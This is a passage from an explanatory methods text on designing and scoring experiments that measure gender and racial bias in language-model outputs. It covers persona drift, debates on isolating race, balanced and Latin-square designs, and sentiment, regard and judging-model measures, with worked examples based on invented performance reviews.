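Stating the other preference as well can keep the main trait from shifting a model's choice, but saying that the person has no preference may not be enough. Ren and colleagues tested five open models in 477 constructed scenarios, some about risk and colour and others about patience and sound. They counted a choice as shifted if changing the main trait moved its probability by more than 15 percentage points. Stating a definite preference, such as a liking for muted colours, reduced the share of scenarios with a shift to between 0% and 3.6%. Stating that the person had no preference left the share between 37.7% and 76.3%.

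This drift can distort the effect a researcher wants to measure. In 60 investment choices, the prompts described a person with no colour preference and brochures whose colours were random. Changing the persona from cautious to risk-seeking raised the probability of choosing the riskier fund by 95 percentage points when that fund had the vivid brochure, but by only 69.5 points when the safer fund had it. These are averages over five models, two of which showed almost no distortion or a slight one in the opposite direction. Some of the models with large distortions could still correctly identify the person as having no colour preference.

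Ren and colleagues had models act as people, but in a performance review the model writes about someone else. If the same drift occurs there, adding "her social class is unknown" to Lakisha's prompt will probably not stop the model from assuming a class, but stating her class might.

### The cost of specifying more

Adding details to a prompt also has a drawback, because they can change how the model fills in details the prompt leaves out. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o-mini act as a shopper and asked whether it would buy each of 40 grocery products at various prices. When a product's price was higher, the model also treated the shopper's last purchase price and the prices of competing products as higher. Simulated demand rose with price before falling, while demand among about 1,000 real respondents fell as prices rose.

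Describing the shopper's age, income and other characteristics improved the simulation. But when Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a rival to Coca-Cola, the simulated shoppers bought Coke whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Real shoppers consider more than price and often don't check the rival's. The researchers then added psychological traits and attitudes to the descriptions in stages, from 14 variables to 30. The error first fell and then rose, perhaps because the model gave the stated details more weight than real shoppers would.

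A bias study faces the same dilemma. If the prompt for Lakisha's review states her age, her birthplace and her parents' occupations, the model has less to infer. But managers rarely include these details when they request a review, and the details may influence the model's output too much. The result then applies only to a request that few people would make.

Extra details can also cause problems. Dafoe and colleagues point out that some combinations become implausible, such as a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law in criminal trials. They also give the example of setting a scenario in the Middle East, which would make "democracy" an even stronger hint about religion, because democracy and a Muslim majority occur together even less often there than in the world as a whole.

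Gui and Toubia's preferred solution is to tell the model how the experiment works. When they stated in the prompt that the price was random, the error fell for every model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%. This suits studies meant to predict shoppers' behaviour accurately. In a bias study, it would reveal the purpose of the test, which may change the model's answers.

A researcher can at least check for drift using negative control outcomes, which are questions whose answers the experiment should not affect. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Illusion of Intervention*. If a simulated patient's race changes depending on which health coach the patient talks to, the model has in effect replaced the patient with someone else. For a performance review, the researcher could ask the model how old Lakisha and Emily are, or whether their parents went to college. Lin and colleagues found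 that adding details closely related to both the treatment and the outcome reduced drift, while less relevant details gave inconsistent results and sometimes increased it. A reasonable compromise is to state only the few details most likely to affect the review, and to run the study both with and without them.

### Whether race can be isolated

Holding Lakisha's social class constant assumes that class is separate from race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects this kind of assumption in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objecting to defining discrimination as the effect of changing someone's race while leaving everything else the same.

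Kohler-Hausmann's argument starts from the constructivist view of race, which she says most academics and judges accept. On this view, slavery, colonisation, segregation and other institutions created racial categories, not biology, and those categories now shape how people interpret everything else about a person. An employer might read the same year out of work as a career break under one name and as unreliability under another. Two résumés with different names are therefore not otherwise identical, because the name changes what the rest means. Treating race as something a researcher can change on its own reduces it to outward signs, such as skin colour or a distinctive name. Better experiments would not answer this objection, because it is to the idea of changing race alone rather than to the practical difficulty of doing so. She adds that the analysis applies, with modifications, to sex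 and other categories.

Lily Hu has made a similar objection to audits of algorithms. According to a summary in the blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), she considers it incoherent to imagine changing a person's race while holding their qualifications and other attributes constant, because race affects those too. The dispute also matters in court because some Supreme Court justices define one legal form of racial discrimination as an outcome caused by race, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*.

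Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, argue that researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by studying how a decision-maker's perception of a trait, such as race, affects the decision. This approach suits language models because an invented supervisor has no race beyond what the prompt conveys. But researchers must then check which race the model infers, and Tonneau and colleagues' low recognition rates suggest that they can't assume it is the intended one. The approach also doesn't fully answer Kohler-Hausmann, who would say that perceiving someone's race changes how one perceives their other qualities.

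Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, accept that race is a social construct but argue that researchers can still study its parts. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*, quotes a summary that includes skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status among these parts. Sen and Wasow propose two kinds of study. One measures the effect of exposure to a racial cue, such as a name. The other measures, within a single racial group, the effect of an element that can vary. For example, a researcher might keep Lakisha's name and change only her neighbourhood or dialect.

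The political scientist Tom Pepinsky endorses the approach but doubts that it fully solves the problem. In *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality* (2014), he suggests that such studies change the conditions under which people encounter and understand race, rather than race itself.

If Kohler-Hausmann is right, a controlled generation study can still show that a model writes different reviews for Lakisha and Emily from the same facts, but researchers cannot describe the difference as the effect of race alone. Whether the difference is discrimination then depends on a moral argument about what the racial category means and what fairness requires in performance reviews.

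Sen and Wasow allow a narrower causal claim, about the effect of a name, a dialect or a neighbourhood. On their account, there is no reason to expect every cue to have the same effect, so the reversals that Tonneau and colleagues found need not be measurement errors. A model could treat users who write in African American Vernacular English worse and users with Black-sounding names slightly better, and both results could be correct. Averaging them into one "effect of race" would hide the difference, and the average would depend on how many cues of each kind the researcher included.

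## How a balanced design separates entity, sentiment and wording

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model writes less favourable performance reviews for women than for men. They choose ten first names for each gender and write three sets of facts about a warehouse supervisor. In the good set, the supervisor met all five targets and sent in every safety report on time. In the mixed set, the supervisor met three targets and sent in one report late. In the poor set, the supervisor met one target and sent in four reports late. These sets are three levels of input sentiment, meaning how favourable the supplied facts are. The researchers also word the request in four ways, such as "Write a short performance review of" and "Draft an annual appraisal for", and collect five reviews for each combination:

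2 genders × 10 names × 3 sets of facts × 4 wordings × 5 samples = 1,200 texts

This design is fully crossed, because every name appears with every set of facts in every wording, and balanced, because each of the 240 combinations produces the same number of reviews. Names can't be crossed with gender, since each name is used for only one gender (Claire is always a woman), so they serve as ten examples of each gender. The 600 reviews of women include 200 for each set of facts and 150 for each wording, as do the 600 reviews of men.

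### What goes wrong without balance

Two factors are uncorrelated if knowing the level of one gives no help in predicting the other. In this design, half of the 400 reviews based on poor facts are about women, as are half of all the reviews. More generally, two factors are uncorrelated if, for every pair of levels,

texts with both levels = (texts with the first level × texts with the second level) ÷ all texts

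For women and poor facts, this gives 600 × 400 ÷ 1,200 = 200, which matches the design. The same calculation works for gender and wording.

Now suppose the researchers took their facts from old reviews, and the women happened to get more of the poor facts. Software scores each review the model writes from −1 (very unfavourable) to +1 (very favourable). Gender has no effect on these reviews, which average 0.70 for good facts, 0.30 for mixed facts and −0.20 for poor facts.

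| Input sentiment | Average score | Reviews of women | Reviews of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.70 | 150 (25%) | 300 (50%) |
| Mixed | 0.30 | 150 (25%) | 150 (25%) |
| Poor | −0.20 | 300 (50%) | 150 (25%) |
| Average over all reviews | | 0.150 | 0.375 |

The women's reviews score 0.225 lower on average, although the model treats women and men identically. The false gap comes from the difference in shares:

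(0.25 − 0.50) × 0.70 + (0.25 − 0.25) × 0.30 + (0.50 − 0.25) × (−0.20) = −0.225

In the balanced design, every bracket is zero, so the false gap is zero whatever the three average scores are. Researchers therefore don't need to know in advance how strongly the facts affect the reviews.

Researchers could instead pick the facts at random for each review. This favours neither gender on average, but the two genders rarely get exactly the same mix of facts. With these scores and 600 reviews per gender, the false gap would have a standard deviation of about 0.02. With 30 reviews per gender, it would be about 0.10, which is as large as many of the effects such studies look for.

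A regression that includes input sentiment could remove the false gap in the table, because both genders appear with every set of facts. This would not work if all the women had unfavorable facts and all the men had favorable ones.

A balanced study can also become unbalanced after it starts. If a model refuses to write some of the harsh reviews of women, the remaining reviews of women will be based on more favorable facts, on average, than the reviews of men. Researchers should therefore report how many texts are missing from each cell.

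### Why the facts range from good to poor

A model may treat women and men differently only when the facts it is given about them are poor. Suppose the true gap between women and men is 0 for good facts, 0 for mixed facts and −0.15 for poor facts. A study that used only good facts would find no bias. The balanced design gives an average gap of −0.05. With 200 reviews per gender at each level, it can also show that the whole gap comes from the poor facts. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

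Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found bias of this kind in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, in which 11 models assigned one of five priority levels to invented emergency calls. Each call had two versions that differed only in a cue for religion, gender or race. The average priorities for the two versions differed by 0.015 levels for six calls about violence in progress, and by 0.207 for the other nine, which were about matters such as loitering or an abandoned bag. The researchers seem to have grouped the calls this way after seeing the results, which exaggerates the contrast. Still, all six calls with almost no bias describe an attack, a fight or a hostage situation, for which the priority definitions leave little doubt about the right level.

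The direction of the bias also depended on the call. In English, Muslim dress or a Muslim name raised urgency by 0.385 levels for a call about a man leaving a bag in a subway station. It lowered urgency by 0.233 levels for a call about a man loitering near a monument, mainly because of large drops in a few models. The average effect over these two calls would be only +0.076 levels.

These calls varied in how clearly the facts determined the answer, which is different from how favourable the facts were, so researchers who vary input sentiment should include mixed facts. Chu and Hou's brand experiment showed the same pattern: a famous name mattered most for products of medium quality.

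Varying the facts also tests whether the study can detect a difference. If reviews based on poor facts score no lower than reviews based on good ones, either the model ignored the facts or the outcome measure doesn't work, and a zero gap between women and men is little evidence of equal treatment. The effect of the facts also helps show how large a gender gap is. In the example, moving from good to poor facts lowers the score by 0.90, so a gender gap of 0.05 is about 6% as large.

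### Wording and order

A single wording can produce a gap that other wordings don't. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six models to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. They balanced the name pairs to separate age from gender, and collected 300,000 responses. The models' preferences depended heavily on the sentence.

Wording can also affect ratings of one gender more than the other. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models act as recruiters and rate candidates from 1 to 10. Some job postings used "agentic" language, which stresses ambition and independence, for example, and others used "communal" language, which stresses cooperation. Women scored 0.82 points lower with the agentic postings, while men's scores did not change. A study with only one type of posting would have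 given a misleading picture of how these models rate women in general.

*BiasLab* (2026) tested ten models on the claim that men make better managers than women and on the reverse claim. All ten leaned towards women, but more by rejecting the first claim than by endorsing the second. Testing only one of the claims would have missed this difference.

The simplest way to control for wording is to use every version equally often for both groups. Guey and colleagues placed each emergency call between an opening phrase, such as "Hi, can you hear me?", and a closing phrase. They had ten such pairs and always used the same pair for both versions of a call. If a phrase makes every call sound more urgent, it raises both scores equally, so the difference between them doesn't change.

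*Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), a study of which groups models choose to write about, instead used one neutral English wording for all 51,840 outputs. Its researchers argue that wording can change the result, so it is wrong to average over wordings as if they were noise. This is a good objection to reporting only an average, since opposite gaps under different wordings would cancel out. But a single wording can't show whether the gap changes with wording, whereas the balanced design lets researchers report the gap for each wording beside the average. The researchers' evidence comes from comparing English with Chinese prompts on one model, and switching languages is a much larger change than rephrasing a request.

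Order can cause similar trouble. If one prompt asks for reviews of both Claire and Daniel, the model may favour whoever comes first. Researchers deal with this by counterbalancing, which means using each order equally often. If g is the true gap between Claire and Daniel and p is the advantage of coming first, then:

- Claire first: measured gap = g + p
- Daniel first: measured gap = g − p
- average of the two = g

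This works only if coming first helps both equally. Bladon and Bent swapped the order of the two countries in their disputes for the same reason. The running example has one employee per prompt, so only the order of the facts could matter. Mentioning a late report may have more effect if it comes last in the prompt.

### Latin squares

Full crossing quickly requires a large number of prompts. Four employees in one prompt can appear in 24 orders, and every new factor multiplies the total. A Latin square keeps the balance with far fewer prompts. Montana State University's *Latin Square Designs* defines it as a square grid in which each treatment appears exactly once in every row and every column. The statistician Ronald Fisher knew such squares from field trials, where they prevent a strip of good soil from giving one crop an advantage. Feature Column's *Latin Squares in Practice and in Theory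 I* credits him with seeing that the rows and columns could represent any two sources of error, not just strips of land.

Suppose the researchers want to test four names with four jobs and four wordings. Testing every combination would take 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts. The names in the table below form a Latin square, which takes only 16. Each name appears once with every job and once with every wording.

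| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse supervisor | Claire, order 1 | Daniel, order 2 | Emily, order 3 | Greg, order 4 |
| Accountant | Daniel, order 3 | Claire, order 4 | Greg, order 1 | Emily, order 2 |
| Sales manager | Emily, order 4 | Greg, order 3 | Claire, order 2 | Daniel, order 1 |
| Lab technician | Greg, order 2 | Emily, order 1 | Daniel, order 4 | Claire, order 3 |

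The numbers represent a fourth factor, the order in which the prompt lists the facts. They form a second Latin square, arranged so that every name also appears with every order exactly once. Together the two squares make a Graeco-Latin square, named for the Latin and Greek letters that statisticians traditionally used for the two sets of treatments. This design balances four factors in 16 prompts, whereas full crossing would need 256. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) uses squares of this kind to balance race, scenario and position across sets of aid requests.

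With fewer prompts, the design can't separate interactions between factors from the effects of the factors themselves. In the table, only Emily appears as a sales manager in wording 1. If that wording makes every sales manager sound bad, the model will seem biased against Emily. With full crossing, all four names would be affected equally. Latin squares therefore suit factors that researchers want to cancel out, such as position in a list, better than factors whose interactions they want to study, such as gender and input sentiment. The factors must also have the same number of levels, a restriction that NIST's *Hyper-Graeco-Latin square designs* notes for the version with five factors, so the three sets of facts and four wordings of the running example would not fit into one square.

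Latin hypercube sampling relaxes that restriction. It selects a limited number of combinations while using each factor's levels about equally often. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias in models, had 134,400 possible combinations of language, context, instruction wording and other prompt features. The researchers drew 300 at a time, so each of the 14 languages appeared about 21 times per sample. They acknowledge that such a sample cannot identify every interaction between factors.

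### Three balanced designs in practice

The largest of three recent designs concerns hiring. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, built profiles of invented software developers from the kinds of details found on Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. They varied skills, experience, daily rate, reputation, work preferences, past employers, education and first name, which suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arabic man. They paired each of 10,800 profiles with each of 16 project descriptions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash score each of the 172,800 pairs three times, on a scale from 0 to 10.

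On average, the names hardly mattered. A European woman's name changed the score by +0.002 points and an Arabic man's by +0.001, whereas too little experience lowered it by 2.25 points. But the design also showed small differences that depended on the candidate's other attributes. When everything else fitted the project perfectly, an Arabic name lowered the score by 0.026 points. For Arabic names, the penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller, and the penalty for having no record on the platform was 0.068 points larger. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applies fundamentally different criteria to different groups. That seems too strong for differences of less than a tenth of a point, though they could still decide between two nearly equal candidates.

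Two features of the study limit what the balance achieved. The levels that Hoffmann and colleagues list for the profiles multiply to 21,600, twice the number of profiles they report, so they may not have crossed every factor fully. They also worded the scoring request only one way. The near-zero averages did not hold for writers of search-engine content, an occupation in which most freelancers on the platform are women. In that occupation, women's names lowered the score on average.

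Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, had six models write as workers in India, producing texts such as a nurse's care report or a driver's trip log. They crossed two genders with 18 personality descriptions, a high and a low version of nine traits. For comparison, they added three prompts without a personality, for a man, a woman and a person of unstated gender. With 50 occupations and two languages, this gave:

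(2 × 18 + 3) × 50 × 2 = 3,900 texts per model, or 23,400 in all

The researchers measured how closely each text resembled language stereotypical of men or of women. Personality sometimes shifted this measure more than gender did. Descriptions related to manipulativeness or callousness moved the texts towards male stereotypes, especially for male workers, while descriptions related to emotionality or openness moved them towards female stereotypes. Agreeableness and honesty also strengthened male stereotypes, although Kumar and colleagues say in places that kind traits weaken them.

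The study also contains an imbalance like the one in the false-gap example. Eighteen of every 19 texts about men or women included a personality, but none of the texts about a person of unstated gender did. Adding a personality moved texts towards male stereotypes, so any comparison with the unstated-gender texts mixes the effect of gender with the effect of personality. This may be partly why men appeared further from those texts than women did. The comparison between men and women is sound, because both received the same personalities, occupations and languages.

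*BIPOLAR* (Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík, 2025) used a balanced design with two real countries, Russia and Ukraine. It included positive and negative statements about 15 types of event, such as fighting, threatening and cooperating, and each statement had a version for each country. Five models, all now several generations old, rated the sentiment of each statement from 0 to 100.

All five models rated the statements about Ukraine more favourably on average. In every model, the total gap between the countries was larger for negative statements than for positive ones, ranging from about 1.2 times as large for Gemini 1.0 to 5 times as large for GPT-4. A test made up only of positive statements would have made GPT-4 look almost neutral. The totals are less useful for judging the absolute size of the gap. If they are sums over the 15 types of event, Mistral's figure for positive statements means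 an average gap of 41 points, which Filip and colleagues describe as slight.

Swapping the country named in a sentence can change more than who acted. "Russia attacked" and "Ukraine attacked" have the same grammar, but a model trained on text about the invasion may interpret the second as describing self-defence. A balanced design gives each country the same mix of statements, but it cannot remove what the model learned about the countries from its training data.

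### Combinations that seldom occur in life

In real life, factors are correlated. Experienced developers charge more, and people with long records on a platform have more reviews. Full crossing breaks these links, so it produces combinations that are rare in reality. One hypothetical developer in Hoffmann and colleagues' study has nine years of experience, charges the lowest rate and has never completed a project on the platform. A third of the study's developers have women's names, whereas about 90% of the real ones have men's. The researchers accept this loss of realism to isolate the effect of each detail.

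The persona study crossed every personality with every occupation, which produced odd combinations such as a babysitter with a psychopathic personality. In one story, he drips water on a child's head and makes him cry. That story may show how a model writes villains rather than how it portrays male babysitters.

Odd combinations also distort the average, because a balanced design gives rare cases as much weight as common ones. Researchers can correct this if they know how often each case occurs in practice:

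expected gap in use = sum, over the sets of facts, of (share in real reviews × gap for those facts)

Suppose again that the gap is −0.15 for poor facts and 0 otherwise. The balanced average is −0.05. If only 10% of real reviews involve poor facts, the expected gap in use is 0.10 × (−0.15) = −0.015. Both averages are correct, but an employer would see the second across all its staff. The relevant gap for an employee who had a poor year is −0.15.

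Reweighting doesn't help if a combination is so odd that the oddness itself affects the model's output. Researchers can leave out such combinations, but they lose information. Hoffmann and colleagues omitted Arabic women because there were so few among the real developers, so their study cannot show whether being both Arabic and a woman has an effect of its own.

Dropping an implausible combination of other factors for both genders is safer than dropping it for only one. Suppose the researchers add rank and length of service to the performance reviews and decide that a director who joined last week is implausible. Removing only the female director would bring back the imbalance they had worked to avoid. If they remove both directors, rank and length of service become correlated with each other, but gender stays uncorrelated with either.

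## How generated text becomes a number

The balanced design in the warehouse example produces 1,200 performance reviews, and researchers need a number for each one before they can compare averages. Their choice of outcome measure determines which differences they can find. If the reviews praise Claire's warmth and Daniel's judgement, a measure of favourability may show no gap, while a count of words about leadership may show a large one.

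### Sentiment and regard

Many studies measure the sentiment of generated text with VADER, a program from 2014. It looks up each word in a list of positive and negative words, adjusts for context using fixed rules, and returns a score from −1 to +1. VADER is fast and always gives the same text the same score. However, it measures how positive the language is overall, which can differ from how the text presents the person it describes.

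Sheng and colleagues introduced regard in 2019 to capture this second quality. Regard is how favourably a text leads most people to see the person or group it describes. The second sentence below is one of their examples, and the first changes only the occupation. The simple sentiment score used here is the number of positive words divided by the total number of positive and negative words. "Happy" is assumed to be the only word in either sentence that appears on the lists.

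| Sentence | Sentiment score | Regard for XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| XYZ was a doctor and her friend was happy. | 1 ÷ (1 + 0) = 1 | Positive |
| XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy. | 1 ÷ (1 + 0) = 1 | Negative |

If a model wrote the first sentence about men and the second about women, this score would show no bias.

To measure regard, Sheng and colleagues had two early language models complete openings about six groups, such as "The woman worked as". They selected 360 of the resulting sentences, half scored positive by VADER and half negative, and replaced the group's name with "XYZ" so that it could not influence the annotators. Three people labelled each sentence for sentiment and regard. They were instructed to change their regard only if the sentence revealed something about the person's character. For example, being murdered by a neighbour has no effect on regard, while being fired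 usually reflects worse on someone than being laid off.

A majority of annotators agreed on a positive, neutral or negative regard label for 302 sentences. Their sentiment and regard labels correlated at 0.95 for openings about reputation, such as "XYZ was known for", but at only 0.70 for openings about jobs. Descriptions of jobs often use neutral words for occupations that people respect or look down on. VADER's scores correlated with the annotators' regard labels at 0.69 for reputation and 0.54 for jobs.

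Sheng and colleagues then trained a classifier, a program that assigns texts to categories, to label regard automatically. It labeled almost 80% of the test sentences correctly, but there were only 30 of them. They ran it on text from GPT-2, an OpenAI model, and found more negative regard for men in sentences about reputation and for women in sentences about jobs.

Researchers still use this classifier, although it was trained on only 212 short sentences. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) points out that such templated sentences prepare a classifier poorly for realistic text. A performance review several paragraphs long is very different from "XYZ worked as a waitress", so anyone using the classifier on reviews should first compare its labels with human readers' labels.

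### Comparing whole distributions

Two groups can have the same average score and still receive very different texts. In 2019, Huang and colleagues therefore compared the full spread of scores. They generated 1,000 continuations for each prompt and scored their sentiment from 0 to 1. They measured the difference between two sets of scores with the Wasserstein-1 distance:

W = average, over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, of |share of A's scores above the cut-off − share of B's scores above it|

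Suppose every review of Claire scores 0.5, while half of Daniel's score 0.2 and half score 0.8. Both average 0.5. For any cut-off between 0.2 and 0.5, all of Claire's reviews score above it but only half of Daniel's do. Between 0.5 and 0.8, none of Claire's do, but half of Daniel's still do. The shares therefore differ by 0.5 over a range of 0.6 and are equal elsewhere:

W = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

Huang and colleagues built two metrics from this distance, and lower values mean fairer treatment on both:

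- **Individual fairness** compares the scores for every pair of names, countries or occupations within the same template, then averages the distances over all pairs and templates.
- **Group fairness** compares all the scores for one group, such as women, with all the scores in the study, then averages the distances over the groups.

With one template and one name per gender, the individual metric in the example is 0.30. The group metric compares each gender's scores with the combined set, in which a quarter of the scores are 0.2, half are 0.5 and a quarter are 0.8. Claire's scores and Daniel's are each at a distance of 0.15 from this set, so the group metric is 0.15.

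The group metric can also miss bias that the individual metric detects. If women score 0.6 and men 0.4 in one template, and the scores are reversed in another, each gender has the same overall mix of scores. The group metric is then 0, while the individual metric is 0.20.

These distances do not show which group the model favours. They also can't be negative, so random variation pushes them above zero even when the model treats both groups alike. A difference in averages has neither problem, so it is useful to report it alongside the distance.

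### Words, length and readability

Word lists measure content more directly than sentiment scores do. Researchers count how often words such as "lead" or "support" appear in each group's texts, or sort the words into topics such as family and career. Topic counts suit summaries of care records, for example, where leaving out a health problem may matter more than the tone.

In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) counted words in political arguments that Meta's Llama 3.3 had written for female or male audiences. "Family" appeared 62 times in the arguments for women and 32 times in those for men, while "innovation" appeared 2 times for women and 27 for men. The largest difference was for "woman", with 248 uses for women and 3 for men, which mostly shows that the model repeated the cue from the prompt. Simple counts also ignore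 context, so "she is not ready to lead" counts as a mention of leadership.

Length and readability are easy to calculate. The Flesch reading ease score, on which higher means easier, is:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Raising the average from 1.5 to 1.6 syllables per word lowers the readability score by about 8.5 points. "Kind" has one syllable and "dependable" has four, so a model that calls one gender "kind" and another "dependable" may produce a gap in scores without making either review harder to follow.

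It is often unclear which group a gap in readability harms. *It's How You Ask* reports that models wrote plainer replies to requests phrased in ways associated with women, and warns that this could reinforce gender bias at work. *Dr. Bias* (2025), a study of medical advice, found the opposite pattern, with models giving longer and more complex advice to intersex patients from Indigenous or Black groups than to White or Asian men and women. Plain language may help a patient, but it can also leave out important details. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) warns that easier text may be oversimplified. Readability scores don't detect such omissions, so researchers also have to check the simpler text for them.

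### Ratings and token probabilities

Researchers can avoid scoring text by asking the model for a rating. Claire and Daniel might both get 4 out of 5, however, even if the model was closer to giving Daniel a 5. Token probabilities reveal this difference. Suppose the model assigns these probabilities to the three ratings it is considering:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claire | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
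| Daniel | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

The expected rating is the sum of each rating multiplied by its probability. The most likely rating is 4 for both, but the expected ratings differ by 0.2. *RBCorr* (2026), which corrects models' preferences for particular answer options, needs these probabilities, so it works only with open models. For closed models, it suggests estimating the preferences from repeated samples, which may be less precise.

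### Judging models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still use the older scorers. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) uses VADER, the regard classifier and a program that detects toxic language. *AccessEval* (2025), a test of disability bias, combines VADER and regard with a judging model, which is a second language model that scores the text against written criteria. Judging models can assess qualities that are hard to capture with a word list, such as whether a review presents someone as a leader.

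Pauli and colleagues used a language model as a judge to study how 13 models write persuasive text for women and men. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 150 requests for personal messages and 150 for political arguments, then made a female and a male version of each. One request was for a message persuading "my female coworker" or "my male coworker" to swap lunch shifts. GPT-4o then compared each pair of resulting texts on 19 qualities, such as politeness and directness, using a scale from −3 to +3. It judged every pair once in each order, and the researchers averaged the two results.

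All 13 models showed stereotypical differences. Texts for women tended to be more affectionate, polite, emotional and relationship-focused, while texts for men tended to be more direct, logical and task-focused. For example, Llama 3.3's text urging a brother to learn a language described this as a game-changer for their careers, while its text for a sister emphasized quality time together.

The messages are better evidence of bias than the arguments. A coworker's gender has little to do with swapping shifts, but the requests for arguments specified "a female audience" or "a male audience", which gave the model a reason to adapt its case.

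A judging model can also make mistakes that people would not. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) used one to look for harmful stereotypes in replies to users with different names. One user asked how many murderers are left in a room of five after "you" kill one. The chatbot answered five, including the user, when the user's name was Rashad, and four when it was Brady. The judging model rated this pair 0.99 for harmful stereotyping, while human raters gave it 0.06. This atypical case was one of the study's three largest disagreements, but it suggests that a judging model may give high stereotyping scores to differences that people regard as ordinary variation.

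### When the scorer creates the bias

A judging model that sees "she" in a review may find the same sentence warmer than it would with "he". The study would then report a gender gap that comes from the scorer. Statisticians call this differential measurement error, meaning that the scorer's average error differs between the groups:

measured gap = true gap + (average error for women − average error for men)

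The true gap here is the one careful human readers would find. If the scorer adds 0.05 to every review of a woman and subtracts 0.05 from every review of a man, its errors average zero overall, but the measured gap differs from the true gap by 0.10. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) derives this result for a study with equal numbers in both groups, so a balanced design does not prevent the problem.

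Highly accurate labels can still distort an estimate. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a drug trial in which annotators recorded whether patients had harmful side effects. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the scale of the regression. Labels from an annotator who made random mistakes gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other annotators were more accurate overall, but each missed side effects in only one group of patients, and their labels gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. Random mistakes in yes-or-no labels shrink the measured difference between groups, while mistakes confined to one group can shrink or exaggerate it.

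Researchers can test a scorer by giving it the same text under different names. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) did this with four hate speech detectors, changing only the targeted group in each sentence. The detectors had balanced accuracies of 95% to 97%, but changing the group reversed at least one classification in 10.5% of the hateful templates for the worst detector and 0.9% for the best.

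*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that choose the better of two answers. They added an identity statement, such as "I am a woman", to the better answer. OpenAI's o4-mini then reversed 18.9% of its previously correct choices, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 10.3%. These models are now old, and the figures may overstate gender bias, since a judge could reasonably mark down any irrelevant opening remark. A comparison with an equally irrelevant sentence that didn't mention gender would have helped.

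The researchers also found that o4-mini reversed 30.5% of its correct choices when they made the worse answer wordier and the better one more concise. If a model writes longer reviews for men, a judge may therefore rate those reviews higher for their length alone.

Pauli and colleagues checked whether gendered words had influenced GPT-4o's scores. They replaced words such as "woman" and "man" in Llama 3.3's texts with neutral ones by hand, then had GPT-4o score the texts again. The average differences on the 19 qualities stayed in almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.991 for messages and 0.987 for arguments. The gendered words therefore do not explain the overall pattern.

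Only about 12% of the messages contained gendered words, so removing those words left most messages unchanged, which makes the result for messages less impressive. The arguments were a harder test, since 98% of those written for women and 73% of those written for men had contained such words. However, a rank correlation measures only whether the order stayed the same, so it would still have been 1 if removing the words had halved every difference. Some arguments also mentioned topics such as reproductive rights, which could still have revealed the intended audience to the judge.

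Human readers also found the texts for women warmer and more caring, and the texts for men more assertive. A second judging model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ranked the differences similarly, with correlations of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models learn from overlapping data and may make the same errors.

Removing names and pronouns cannot correct every error. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than a million social media posts whose writers had tagged their own mood. Word lists, trained classifiers and language models all made more errors on men's posts, although none was given the writer's gender. If a classifier misses 20% of women's lonely posts and 30% of men's, women will seem to express loneliness 14% more often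 (0.8 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.14), even if there is no real difference. The study compared posts by the gender of the writer, not of the person described, but a scorer could make similar errors if a model writes about women and men in different styles, even after researchers mask the names.

### Correcting scores with human labels

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, describe a way to estimate the scorer's error and remove it. For the performance reviews, it works as follows:

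1. Score all 1,200 reviews with the judging model. Suppose women score 0.12 lower than men.
2. Choose a random sample, for example 100 reviews of each gender, and have people score it carefully.
3. Subtract the human score from the model's score for each review in the sample. Suppose this error averages −0.06 for women and +0.02 for men.
4. Subtract one average from the other to find how much the scorer's errors distort the gap: −0.06 − 0.02 = −0.08.
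5. Subtract that distortion from the original gap: −0.12 − (−0.08) = −0.04.
6. Repeat the calculation on many random resamples of both sets of reviews, to show how uncertain the corrected gap is.

In this example, two thirds of the original gap came from the scorer.

Ludwig and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of bills in the United States Congress, whose policy topics trained annotators had already labelled. They drew 5,000 bills at a time and used the human labels for only 250. Estimates from a language model's labels alone were often badly biased, and they changed with the model and the wording of its instructions. The corrected estimates had almost no bias and were more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone, because the model's labels added information from the other bills.

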